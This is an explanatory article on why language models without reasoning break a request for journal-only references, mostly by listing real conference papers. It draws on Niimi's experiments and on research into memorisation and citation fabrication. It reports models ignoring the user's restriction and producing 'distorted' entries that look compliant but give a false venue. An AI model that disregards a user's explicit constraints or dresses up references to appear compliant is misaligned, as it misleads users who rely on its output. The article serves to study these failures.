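# Why language models without reasoning repeat familiar publication venues and ignore restrictions on their output

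## What is a model doing when it gives a reference from memory?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. When a student asks for ten journal articles on a topic, the model writes ten entries with authors, titles, venues and page numbers. If it has no search engine or library database to consult, everything in those entries comes from what it learned in training. Some entries are exact, some give a real paper with wrong details, and some give a paper that doesn't exist. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked two models for journal articles only and found that, without a reasoning step, they broke this restriction in 66 to 75% of their entries, mostly by listing real conference papers.

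### Tokens, training and sampling

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might split into six tokens: this, is, prepo, ster, ous and the exclamation mark. A model's vocabulary usually holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model computes how probable each of them is as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole reference is therefore a product:

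P(reference) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the tokens of the reference in order, and the bar means "given". Every factor also depends on the user's request, which comes before the answer. This procedure never uses a list of papers. A venue appears in the answer because its tokens were probable after those authors and that title.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers have the model predict the next token throughout a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) lists web pages, books, academic publications, technical blogs and online discussions among the usual sources of this text.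 A famous paper appears in many of these sources, often with its title and first author, but less often with its volume and page numbers.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score is often based on a prediction of what people would prefer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes the whole sequence, from pretraining through two intermediate stages to supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

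*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the Olmo developers used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for the intermediate stages and 45 billion for everything after that, which makes pretraining about 130 times as large as the final stages. These counts suggest that most of the references a model can reproduce come from pretraining, before anyone trained it to respect a restriction. Token counts do not measure influence, however, and a short final stage can change how a model answers.

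The reference a model gives also depends on how the software picks each token. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, adjusts the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If two venues have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Niimi ran the 2026 experiment at 1.0, the value that Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends for its models. At that setting, the same request can return different references from one run to the next.

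### Answering at once and reasoning first

A reasoning model writes intermediate working before its answer. The working is made of ordinary tokens, and the answer depends on it as it does on the rest of the preceding text. Given a request for journal papers only, the model might name a paper in its working, write that it appeared at a conference, and move on to another candidate before writing the first entry of the answer.

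A non-reasoning model begins its answer immediately, and each part of a reference narrows what can follow. Niimi's prompt asked for the author, year and title before the journal name, so the model had already named a paper when it reached the venue, and only the venue was left to fill in.

"Non-reasoning" often means a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, describes a setting that controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds. The lowest value, "none", is the default. Niimi compared "none" with "medium" on GPT-5.2, and "minimal" with "high" on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each comparison used a single model, so a difference in the answers points to the setting rather than to which papers the model had memorised.

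Switching reasoning off does not always stop it completely. Google warns that its "minimal" setting matches no thinking for most queries but does not guarantee it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes an open model, Qwen3-8B, solving a competition mathematics problem in its no-think mode. The space reserved for reasoning stayed empty, but the visible answer contained phrases such as "wait". *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports the same leak and finds that changes to training alone reduce it but do not remove it. Writing out steps helps more with mathematics than with a reading list. Niimi also required a fixed format with no explanation, which left little room for reasoning in the answer itself, though Gemini may have reasoned without showing it in some runs.

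Users cannot turn off reasoning in some of the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none" as a reasoning setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that thinking is always on for those two models and for Claude Opus 5.5, and that the model determines when and how much to think. Answers without reasoning now come mostly from faster and cheaper models, or from applications that turn reasoning down to save time.

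### Closed-book questions

Answering without search or a database is called closed-book question answering, a term from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They compared the model to a student who must study everything before the exam and may bring no notes. They trained T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion weights, to answer trivia questions without any supporting text. Larger versions did better, and the best version scored 61.6% on a set of quiz questions. Roberts and colleagues also pointed out that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

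A model can also fail to recall a fact that was in its training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models with and without a passage from their pretraining data that contained the answer. Every model did much better with the passage. The larger models needed it less, which fits the idea that they had memorised more.

Trivia answers are harder to grade than references. When Roberts and colleagues went through 150 answers that their automatic check had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. The others used a different wording, gave a correct answer missing from the key, or responded to a question that nobody could answer without more context. A complete reference, or record, consists of fields (title, authors, year, venue, volume, pages) whose values anyone can look up. In the 2025 study, Niimi graded seven fields separately, ignoring capital letters and common abbreviations but requiring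 numbers to match exactly. This kind of grading can show that a model got the title right and the pages wrong, where a trivia score would record a single failure.

The venue (the journal, conference or preprint server where a paper appeared) needs more care than the other fields, because a computer science paper can have several.

### Journals, conferences and preprints

Mathematicians and physicists normally send new results straight to a journal. *A Guide for New Program Committee Members at Theoretical Computer Science Conferences* (2021) explains that computer scientists usually submit theirs to a conference first and later expand only some of those papers into full journal versions. In artificial intelligence, the leading conferences include NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and the annual AAAI conference. These conferences are selective, and anonymous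 experts review the submissions. According to the guide, prestigious theory conferences accept around 30% of submissions, and the best specialised ones accept a smaller share.

Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, wrote that this culture differs from that of all other disciplines. In their account, journals provide a strict review with several rounds of revision, which conferences usually lack. That is one reason a reader might want only journal articles.

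Many papers also appear as preprints, which authors post on a public server, usually arXiv, without waiting for peer review. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) cites a count by Sutton and Gong, who found that 23% of the papers at top computer science conferences in 2017 were on arXiv. Authors had posted 56% of those before or during review. The same work may therefore exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, perhaps with three different years. Niimi had to check by hand whether a paper on arXiv had a later peer-reviewed version.

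"Peer-reviewed" and "journal article" are separate requirements. A NeurIPS paper is peer-reviewed but is not a journal article, and a preprint with no later publication is neither. A user who asks for "peer-reviewed journal articles" excludes most of the famous recent papers in artificial intelligence, even those that were peer-reviewed, because they did not appear in journals.

You can't always tell from the numbers in a record whether it names a journal or a conference. The paper that introduced Informer, a forecasting model, appeared at the AAAI conference, but its record has a volume (35), an issue (12) and a page range, as a journal article's would. Some venues are both. Halpern and Parkes note that the journal *ACM Transactions on Graphics* publishes every technical paper from the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in special issues.

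### Violation, distortion and fabrication

Niimi sorts the ways a model can fail a journal-only request into three types. As an invented example of all three, suppose that Okafor and Lindqvist presented a paper, "Sparse Routing for Long Documents", at NeurIPS in 2021, and that it has no journal version. A user asks for journal articles only.

| Type of error | What the model writes | What is wrong |
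|---|---|---|
| Violation | Okafor & Lindqvist (2021). Sparse Routing for Long Documents. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*, 34, 10211–10223. | Nothing in the record; it is a conference paper |
| Distortion | Okafor & Lindqvist (2021). Sparse Routing for Long Documents. *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, 33(8), 3011–3024. | The paper exists, but not in that journal |
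| Fabrication | Okafor & Lindqvist (2022). Sparse Routing in Language Models: A Survey. *IEEE Access*, 10, 48120–48139. | No such paper exists |

The entry that violates the user's restriction is the only accurate one of the three. Someone who checks only that the venue is a journal would reject it and keep the other two, which appear to comply but are false.

These types concern the restriction, so they don't cover every mistake. A real journal article with the wrong page numbers fits none of them, and a conference paper listed under its own venue counts as a violation whether or not its year is correct. Niimi therefore scores accuracy separately, from 0 for a paper that does not exist to 2 for a fully correct record, regardless of venue. The labels also describe the output, not its cause. A model that never learned the true venue could produce a "distortion", although the word may suggest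 that the model remembered the venue and replaced it.

### Two ways to repeat a familiar venue

A model can print "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems", the title of the NeurIPS proceedings, for two different reasons, one of which is recall. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 appeared there, in volume 33, on pages 1877 to 1901. The venue is familiar because the paper is famous, and when Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers in the 2025 study, the model reproduced all of these details correctly.

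The other is probabilistic completion, in which the model fills a field it does not remember with a value that is likely given the fields already written. In the same study, GPT-4.1 placed the Switch Transformers paper in volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings, with the year 2023 and a precise page range. NeurIPS was a reasonable guess for a well-known paper on large neural networks, but the paper had appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022. The two records look equally credible, and a reader can tell them apart only by checking the real publication. A model is more likely to recall a record that occurs more often in the training text.

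A model can seem to break a restriction either because it ignored the restriction or because it recalled the wrong venue. If it answers a request for journal papers only with the GPT-3 paper and correctly gives the venue as NeurIPS, it has ignored the restriction. If it answers with Switch Transformers "at NeurIPS", the paper satisfies the request because it was published in a journal, and only the venue is wrong.

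A model completing a reference from memory can also name a journal for a paper that didn't appear in one. GPT-4.1 listed the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation under a journal, the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, instead of NeurIPS, although Niimi's prompt in that study asked only for recent academic papers. The output form labeled the venue field "journal", which may have influenced the model. Even so, a journal's name on a conference paper is not enough to show that the model changed the venue to comply with a restriction.

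## How often do models ignore a request for journal articles only?

Niimi posted the most direct test of this question on 4 January 2026. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke the journal-only restriction in 74.8% of its entries and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0%, by listing papers that they labelled as conference papers or preprints. With reasoning, the rates were 13.2% and 26.0%. These percentages depend a good deal on how Niimi worded the request.

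### The prompt and the checks

Niimi chose 25 topics in computer science and asked each model for ten articles per topic, once with reasoning and once with reasoning off or at its minimum. This produced 250 records for each combination of model and setting, or 1,000 altogether. Niimi and twenty students then checked by hand whether each paper existed and whether its details were right.

The prompt requested famous articles from peer-reviewed journals, with every field filled in and no explanation. It also prohibited refusals and answers such as "I don't know". A model that could recall only six suitable articles on a topic therefore could not return just those six, or note that the other four came from conferences, without breaking the instructions. In the 2025 citation-count study, by contrast, Niimi had let the model leave uncertain fields empty.

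The word "famous" made the restriction harder to follow because it favoured conference papers, which the restriction excluded. Niimi made the restriction strict to see what models do when they cannot easily satisfy an instruction with the references they produce most readily.

### Violations, distortions and fabrications

The table shows the share of each model's 250 records that had each type of error. The "change" columns show the difference that reasoning made, in percentage points. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test and give the probability of a difference at least that large if the reasoning setting had no effect.

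| Type of error | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Change | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any violation** | 74.8% | 13.2% | −61.6 (p < 0.001) | 66.0% | 26.0% | −40.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Listed as a conference paper | 64.0% | 11.6% | −52.4 (p < 0.001) | 57.6% | 24.0% | −33.6 (p < 0.001) |
| Listed as an arXiv preprint | 10.8% | 1.6% | −9.2 (p < 0.001) | 8.4% | 2.0% | −6.4 (p < 0.01) |
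| **Any distortion** | 4.8% | 10.8% | +6.0 (p < 0.05) | 6.8% | 12.8% | +6.0 (p < 0.05) |
| Conference paper listed under a journal | 2.8% | 9.2% | +6.4 (p < 0.01) | 4.4% | 10.0% | +5.6 (p < 0.05) |
| Preprint listed under a journal | 2.0% | 1.6% | −0.4 (not significant) | 2.4% | 2.8% | +0.4 (not significant) |
| **Fabrication** | 8.8% | 10.8% | +2.8 (not significant) | 6.0% | 12.0% | +6.0 (p < 0.05) |

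The table's fabrication rate of 8.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning is probably a misprint for 8.0%. A rate of 8.8% would mean 22 records, but Niimi separately counts 20 papers that do not exist, which is 8.0%. The printed change of 2.8 points also fits 8.0%, since 10.8 minus 8.0 is 2.8. The difference does not affect anything below.

Most of the violations were conference papers, which accounted for 160 of GPT-5.2's 187 violations without reasoning and 144 of Gemini's 165. One was the Informer paper. The model gave every detail correctly, from the seven authors to the pages in the AAAI proceedings, but the prompt had asked for a journal. A reader could have noticed the violation from the venue alone, since the name of the proceedings contains the word "Conference".

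A conference paper would hardly count as a failure for a user who cared about peer review but not about the type of venue. That user would object mainly to the preprints, which made up 10.8% of GPT-5.2's entries without reasoning and 8.4% of Gemini's. Someone compiling a review that admits only journal articles would have to discard the conference papers too.

With reasoning, both models produced far fewer violations but more distortions. Distortions rose from 12 records to 27 for GPT-5.2 and from 17 to 32 for Gemini. Gemini's fabrications also rose, from 15 to 30. A later section discusses why reasoning has these effects.

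The p-values for these smaller changes are less reliable than they look. Fisher's test assumes that the 250 records are independent, but the ten records on each topic are related. If nearly all the famous papers on a topic appeared at conferences, a model is likely to make the same mistake several times in that list, so the results contain less information than 250 unrelated records would. This hardly matters for a fall of 40 or 62 points, but it could matter for a rise of six.

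### How accurate were the answers without reasoning?

Niimi concludes that models without reasoning break the restriction but "maintain factual accuracy". The accuracy scores, which don't take the restriction into account, only partly support this.

| Accuracy score | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: real paper, all details correct | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |
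| 1: real paper, some details wrong | 90 | 57 | 77 | 97 |
| 0: no such paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Mean score | 1.480 | 1.556 | 1.572 | 1.372 |

Gemini was more accurate without reasoning, with 158 fully correct records against 123 with reasoning. GPT-5.2 was less accurate without it, with 140 against 166. Neither model was reliable without reasoning. GPT-5.2 made an error or named a nonexistent paper in 110 of its 250 records (44%), and Gemini did so in 92 (37%).

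Many of the violations also contained these errors. Niimi does not report how many violations were fully correct, but we can calculate the minimum number with errors from the two tables. GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced 187 violations and only 140 fully correct records of any kind. Even if all 140 were violations, the other 47 violations, a quarter of the total, each contained at least one error.

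The true number of violations with wrong details is probably higher, because some of the 140 correct records were presumably real journal articles. If no record counts as more than one type of error, 12 of the 90 real papers with wrong details were distortions, so at most 78 could be violations. Between 58% and 75% of GPT-5.2's violations were therefore correct in every detail, like the Informer record. The same reasoning gives a much wider range for Gemini, from 7 to 60 violations with wrong details out of 165.

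Niimi's totals do not show which fields were wrong in these records. In one published example, also from a model without reasoning, the model gave the correct journal and pages for "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks" (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, pages 1 to 48). But it gave the year as 2021 instead of 2023, the volume as 22 instead of 24 and the number as 1 instead of 43, and it left out one of the six authors. This record meets the restriction, but a librarian searching by volume and year would not find the article.

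The claim of accuracy holds up better for the type of venue. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 listed 167 conference papers under either a conference or a journal, and 160 of them (96%) were under a conference. For Gemini, it was 144 of 155 (93%). These models rarely presented a conference paper as a journal article, even though the prompt gave them a reason to do so. Their mistakes were mostly in other details.

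### Could the models have met the request?

According to Niimi, the models could not satisfy the journal-only restriction from what they had learned. On this account, a model includes conference papers because it has no suitable journal articles to list. GPT-5.2's results with reasoning count against this explanation.

The evidence comes from a calculation that Niimi does not make. If the three types of error do not overlap, subtracting them from 100% leaves the share of entries that were real papers from an acceptable venue, whether or not their other details were right:

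- GPT-5.2 with reasoning: 100 − 13.2 − 10.8 − 10.8 = 65.2%
- GPT-5.2 without reasoning: 100 − 74.8 − 4.8 − 8.8 = 11.6% (or 12.4%, if the fabrication rate was really 8.0%)

With reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave an average of six or seven real journal articles per list of ten, compared with about one without reasoning. Gemini gave about five with reasoning (49%) and two without (21%).

The types might overlap, since a made-up conference paper could count as both a fabrication and a violation. If Niimi had counted every fabricated record twice, once under each type, GPT-5.2's shares would be 76% with reasoning and 20% without, so the gap would remain about as large.

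The accuracy scores lead to a similar conclusion without any assumption about overlap. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced 166 fully correct records and only 33 violations, so at least 133 of its records were fully correct and followed the restriction. Without reasoning, it produced only 63 entries that were not violations, including distortions and any fabricated journal articles. The same model produced both sets of answers without a search tool, so the additional articles must have been in its weights. Without reasoning, it could have listed many of them but usually listed other papers.

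GPT-5.2 may still have been unable to meet the request in full. The 133 correct records average just over five per topic, and the prompt asked for ten. The model may have known only two suitable articles on some topics and all ten on others. The journal articles may also have been less famous than the conference papers they replaced, in which case reasoning helped the model follow one part of the request but made it follow another part less well. Missing knowledge could explain some of the violations, but it cannot explain most of the difference between the two settings.

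Distortions and fabrications also increased too little to account for the drop in violations. GPT-5.2's violations fell by 61.6 points with reasoning, while the other two types of error together rose by less than nine. Acceptable articles replaced most of the eliminated violations. Gemini gained less from reasoning, as its violations fell by 40 points and its other errors rose by 12, but acceptable articles still replaced more than two-thirds of the eliminated violations.

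### How far the percentages apply

All four sets of answers came from prompts that asked for journal articles only. Niimi did not also ask the same models for famous papers of any kind, so the results cannot show how much the restriction changed their answers. For example, GPT-5.2 without reasoning had a violation rate of 74.8%. The restriction could have reduced the share of conference papers and preprints by about a fifth, from 95%, or it could have had no effect because the share would have been about 75% anyway.

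The percentages also depend on the field. In medicine, where researchers normally publish in journals, a model that ignored the restriction completely might still appear to follow it. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. They required the title, authors, journal, year and the paper's ID number in a database.

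When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was correct in 97.1% of cases and the full author list in only 51.7%. When the paper was real but no identifier led to it, the journal was correct in 67.7% of cases. Together, these figures imply that the models got the journal right for about 89% of the real papers they named. They were much worse at naming real papers, since the researchers could not find the paper named in 55.4% of all responses.

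Topaz and colleagues did not test whether models follow a request for journal articles only, but their results suggest that such a request would have little effect in fields where nearly every paper a model has memorized is a journal article, because it would exclude almost nothing. Niimi's rates of 66% and 75% therefore should not be applied to medicine, and probably not to other fields that publish mainly in journals.

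Niimi tested only two models, one of them from Google's faster and cheaper Flash line, and model size may affect the results. Topaz and colleagues tested several sizes of model from some developers, and in each case the smallest produced the fewest real papers with a working identifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced such papers in 13.1% of its responses, compared with 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that has memorized more papers can cite more journal articles, but also more conference papers.

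### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the journal-only test on newer models. The closest study is *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026). It gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 1,000 journal papers from many fields and asked for 20 relevant references for each. Every request was run at both low and high reasoning effort, with no search tool, required format or restriction on venue.

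A program then looked for each reference in four scholarly databases. It counted a reference as verified if it found a record with a closely matching title, a similar author list and the same first author. The average share of verified references rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, and it rose in every group of fields that the researchers compared. The share of references with correct details rose from 61.5% to 71.7%.

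More reasoning made GPT-5.5's references easier to verify when the prompt did not restrict the venue. In Niimi's test, which did restrict it, reasoning made Gemini less accurate and GPT-5.2 slightly more accurate. The restriction may make reasoning harmful in some cases, but the two studies also differ in their models, topics, prompts and reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 can still reason before it answers, even at low effort.

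The study by Mobini and colleagues also can't show how often GPT-5.5 named the right kind of venue, because their check covered titles, authors, years and identifiers, but not the journal or conference. If GPT-5.5 had listed a NeurIPS paper under a journal but given the other details correctly, the program could have counted the reference as both verified and correct.

Two other studies from 2026 leave the same gap. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested instructions about publication dates, breadth of coverage and what a model may say about its training, but none about venues. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references models produced from memory, excluded GPT-5.2 and models built specifically for reasoning, so it does not compare answers given with and without reasoning.

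Some newer models might refuse to give a reference even though Niimi's prompt forbade this, a possibility that the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could not show. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, stating that it could not supply reliable details. A repeat of Niimi's test would have to count refusals separately, because a model that declines half the time could have a low violation rate without being any better at choosing journal articles.

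## Which references can a model reproduce correctly?

The references a model gets right from memory are mostly to famous papers, whose details appeared many times in its training text. Researchers reached this explanation after counting how many references models made up.

### Early counts of fabricated references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write 84 short papers, half with GPT-3.5 and half with GPT-4, on 42 general topics such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They then searched databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites for all 636 references. They found no matching work for 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's. In six earlier studies combined, 51% of 732 references had no matching work.

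GPT-3.5 got some detail wrong in 43% of its references to real works, and GPT-4 did so in 24%. The mistakes were usually in years, volumes, issues or pages. When either model fabricated an article, it usually named a real journal. Only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that does not exist.

Research on memorisation shows that a model can reproduce a text exactly by prediction if the text occurred often enough in training. Walters and Wilder reasoned that if ChatGPT only predicted words, all of its references should be wrong. They suggested that the software might try to recognise references and copy them exactly, but sometimes fail. The memorisation research makes this separate mechanism unnecessary.

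More recent rates depend heavily on the request. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders and could not trace 19.9% of its 176 references. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the same model fabricated 35.9%. Other models show a similar difference:

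| Model | Request that let the model choose the papers | Fabricated | Fabricated in the biomedical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Short papers on general topics | 55% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | Reviews on mental disorders | 19.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Recent papers in computer science | 17% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Famous journal articles in computer science | 8–11% | 36.4% |

The last two rows use Niimi's 2025 and 2026 studies. In the biomedical test, the model had to supply a paper for one particular statement, whereas a model given only a topic can list the papers it remembers best. The studies also differ in field and in how they checked the references, so the table is only a rough comparison, but it shows why a single "fabrication rate" for a model means little.

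Newer models do better on the harder task but still make errors. GPT-5.5 fabricated 14.5% of its references in the biomedical test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of responses with every checked field correct, at 54.6%.

Users may still encounter more fabricated references than before. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on mathematical questions. The newer models cited so much more that the number of fabricated references per answer rose in every pair, even where the fabrication rate did not. They may cite more because developers now train models to cite sources they find with search tools, and the models keep citing when they have no such tools.

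### How repetition leads to exact recall

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often models reproduce their training text exactly. They mainly tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models in four sizes, on passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection those models were trained on. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and had it always pick the most probable next token. They counted the passage as memorised only if the model reproduced all 50 tokens correctly.

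Fifty tokens averaged about 127 characters, but a full reference can be longer. In Niimi's 2025 study, GPT-4.1 correctly reproduced the reference for Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model, which has roughly 240 characters.

Carlini and colleagues compared passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the Pile. The share that a model could reproduce rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of that number:

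share reproduced ≈ a + b × log(number of occurrences)

On such a line, going from 10 occurrences to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A paper with 1,000 mentions in the training text is therefore much easier to recall than one with 10, although each mention helps less than the one before.

Larger models and longer prompts also increased reproduction. A model with ten times as many weights reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model reproduced 33% of them after 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% after 450. Good guessing could not account for these results, because a GPT-2 model trained on a different collection completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

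A request for papers on a topic contains almost none of the text of any particular reference, which should make recall harder. But once the model has written the authors and title, they can help it recall the venue if they are correct.

The pattern was less regular in other model families. T5 more easily reproduced passages that occurred 138 to 158 times than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, because many in the first group were mostly blank space. An OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training text, which also differed somewhat from the Pile. The number of mentions that is enough for one model may therefore be too low for another.

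### What later work adds

*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in memorisation research, and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions. Other recent work revises the account of how this effect applies to references.

Frequent text may have a greater advantage than the straight line suggests. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes research from 2022 that found a superlinear relationship, meaning that models produce a text more than ten times as often when it has ten times as many copies. Both results can be true because Carlini and colleagues gave the model the beginning of each passage, while the other research counted what models produced without that help. The second method is closer to a request for papers on a topic.

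References to the same paper also rarely repeat word for word. Some lists give first names and others initials, and some shorten the title of the proceedings to "NeurIPS". According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models can assemble a memory from partly overlapping texts. *Merlin* (2026) cites an estimate by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies. If this holds for references, a famous paper should keep most of its advantage despite differences in citation style.

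The amount of other training text matters too, because the same number of copies leaves a weaker memory when the rest of the training text is larger. *Hubble* (2025) tested this effect, called dilution. Its main experiment used models with 1 and 8 billion weights, trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted test passages. A paper that one model has memorized might therefore be remembered less reliably by a model of the same size trained on five times as much text.

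### Niimi's test with 100 references

In 2025, Niimi applied these ideas to references by asking GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each of twenty computer science topics. The model had no search tool, and the papers did not have to come from journals. Niimi looked up all 100 records in Google Scholar and found that 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 17 described papers that did not exist.

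To find out whether fame explained the difference, Niimi used each paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its record occurred in the training text. A program compared each generated record for a real paper with the correct one. It converted both into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computed the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

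Among 81 real papers, the correlation between this similarity and the natural logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. The logarithm accounted for 56% of the variation in similarity. The fitted line was:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The line gives a similarity of about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.74 for one with 1,000. The records also varied less around the line as citations increased. Niimi reads this as a shift from guessing to recall, though some narrowing was inevitable because similarity cannot exceed 1 and the most cited papers were already close to that limit.

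### Two thresholds, at 90 and 1,250 citations

The straight line passes 1 at about 20,000 citations, which is impossible for this measure. Niimi therefore also fitted a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape and levels off. For this fit, Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.360 + 0.523 × ln(citations)))

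The curve is halfway up, and steepest when plotted against ln(citations), where the expression in the inner brackets equals zero. That happens when ln(citations) = 2.360 / 0.523 = 4.51, or at about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to move from guessing a record to recalling it.

The halfway point is midway between the worst and best similarities in the sample, so it does not mark a 50% chance of a correct record. A single record worse than any in the sample could have moved it, and Niimi gives no margin of error. An earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), used the same data but rounded 4.51 up to 5 and put the threshold at roughly 100 citations.

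Niimi based the second threshold on a cluster of papers rather than on the curve. Many similarities were close to 1 where the logarithm of the citation count was around 7, and Niimi took the least cited paper in that cluster, "Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data", as the boundary. It had 1,248 citations. Niimi writes that above this number, GPT-4.1 had memorised papers nearly word for word.

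That conclusion is too strong. The least cited paper in a group of good records shows where good records start to become common, but some records above that point can still be wrong. The Switch Transformers paper had 3,143 citations and the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218, yet GPT-4.1 named the wrong venue for both. Niimi's own curve reaches 80% of its full height at 1,248 citations and 95% only at about 25,000.

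The study's averages lead to the same conclusion. Niimi divided the records at the median of 818 citations and reported mean accuracy scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, of 1.245 for the more cited group and 0.725 for the less cited one. These averages fit a split into 49 and 51 records, which would give the more cited group 61 points in total, 12 more than if every record had scored 1. Since a fully correct record scores 2 and a fabricated one scores 0, this group must have had 12 more fully correct records than fabricated ones. The whole study had only 15 fully correct records, so between 12 and 15 of the 49 were fully correct, which is less than a third. A high citation count made it likely that the paper existed, but most of these records still contained an error.

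### How much the citation count explains

The comparison of the two groups may exaggerate the effect of citations on accuracy because it includes all 100 records, including fabricated papers, which have no citations of their own. At least 14 of the 17 fabricated records were in the less cited group and lowered its average. Without the fabricated records, the difference between the two averages would shrink from 0.52 to between 0.16 and 0.33. The correlation of 0.75 avoids this problem because it covers only real papers.

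Its weakness is a lenient similarity measure. One record listed "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention" with invented co-authors, a wrong venue and false page numbers, and still scored 0.798. Another combined the author list from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, with a title that does not exist, and scored 0.914. A wrong volume or page number barely changes a record's meaning, so it has little effect on the score. The correlation therefore shows that records of highly cited papers are closer to the truth, but they may still contain errors.

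Citation count is also an indirect measure of how often a reference occurs in training text. Niimi chose Google Scholar because it covers preprints, reports and teaching materials as well as journals, so it is closer to the mix of text on the web. But Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, and GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. A paper from early 2024 could have gained most of its citations after that cutoff. Some citations are also in paywalled articles that may not be in the training text, and developers often remove duplicate pages.

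The sample is also limited to one model and one field, and the five papers on a topic are not independent of each other. GPT-4.1 chose the papers, so a little-known paper entered the study only if the model could name it. A random selection of little-known papers would probably have had worse results. The thresholds are rough positions on a gradual slope for GPT-4.1, not rules that a user could apply to another model.

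### Famous papers and recent papers

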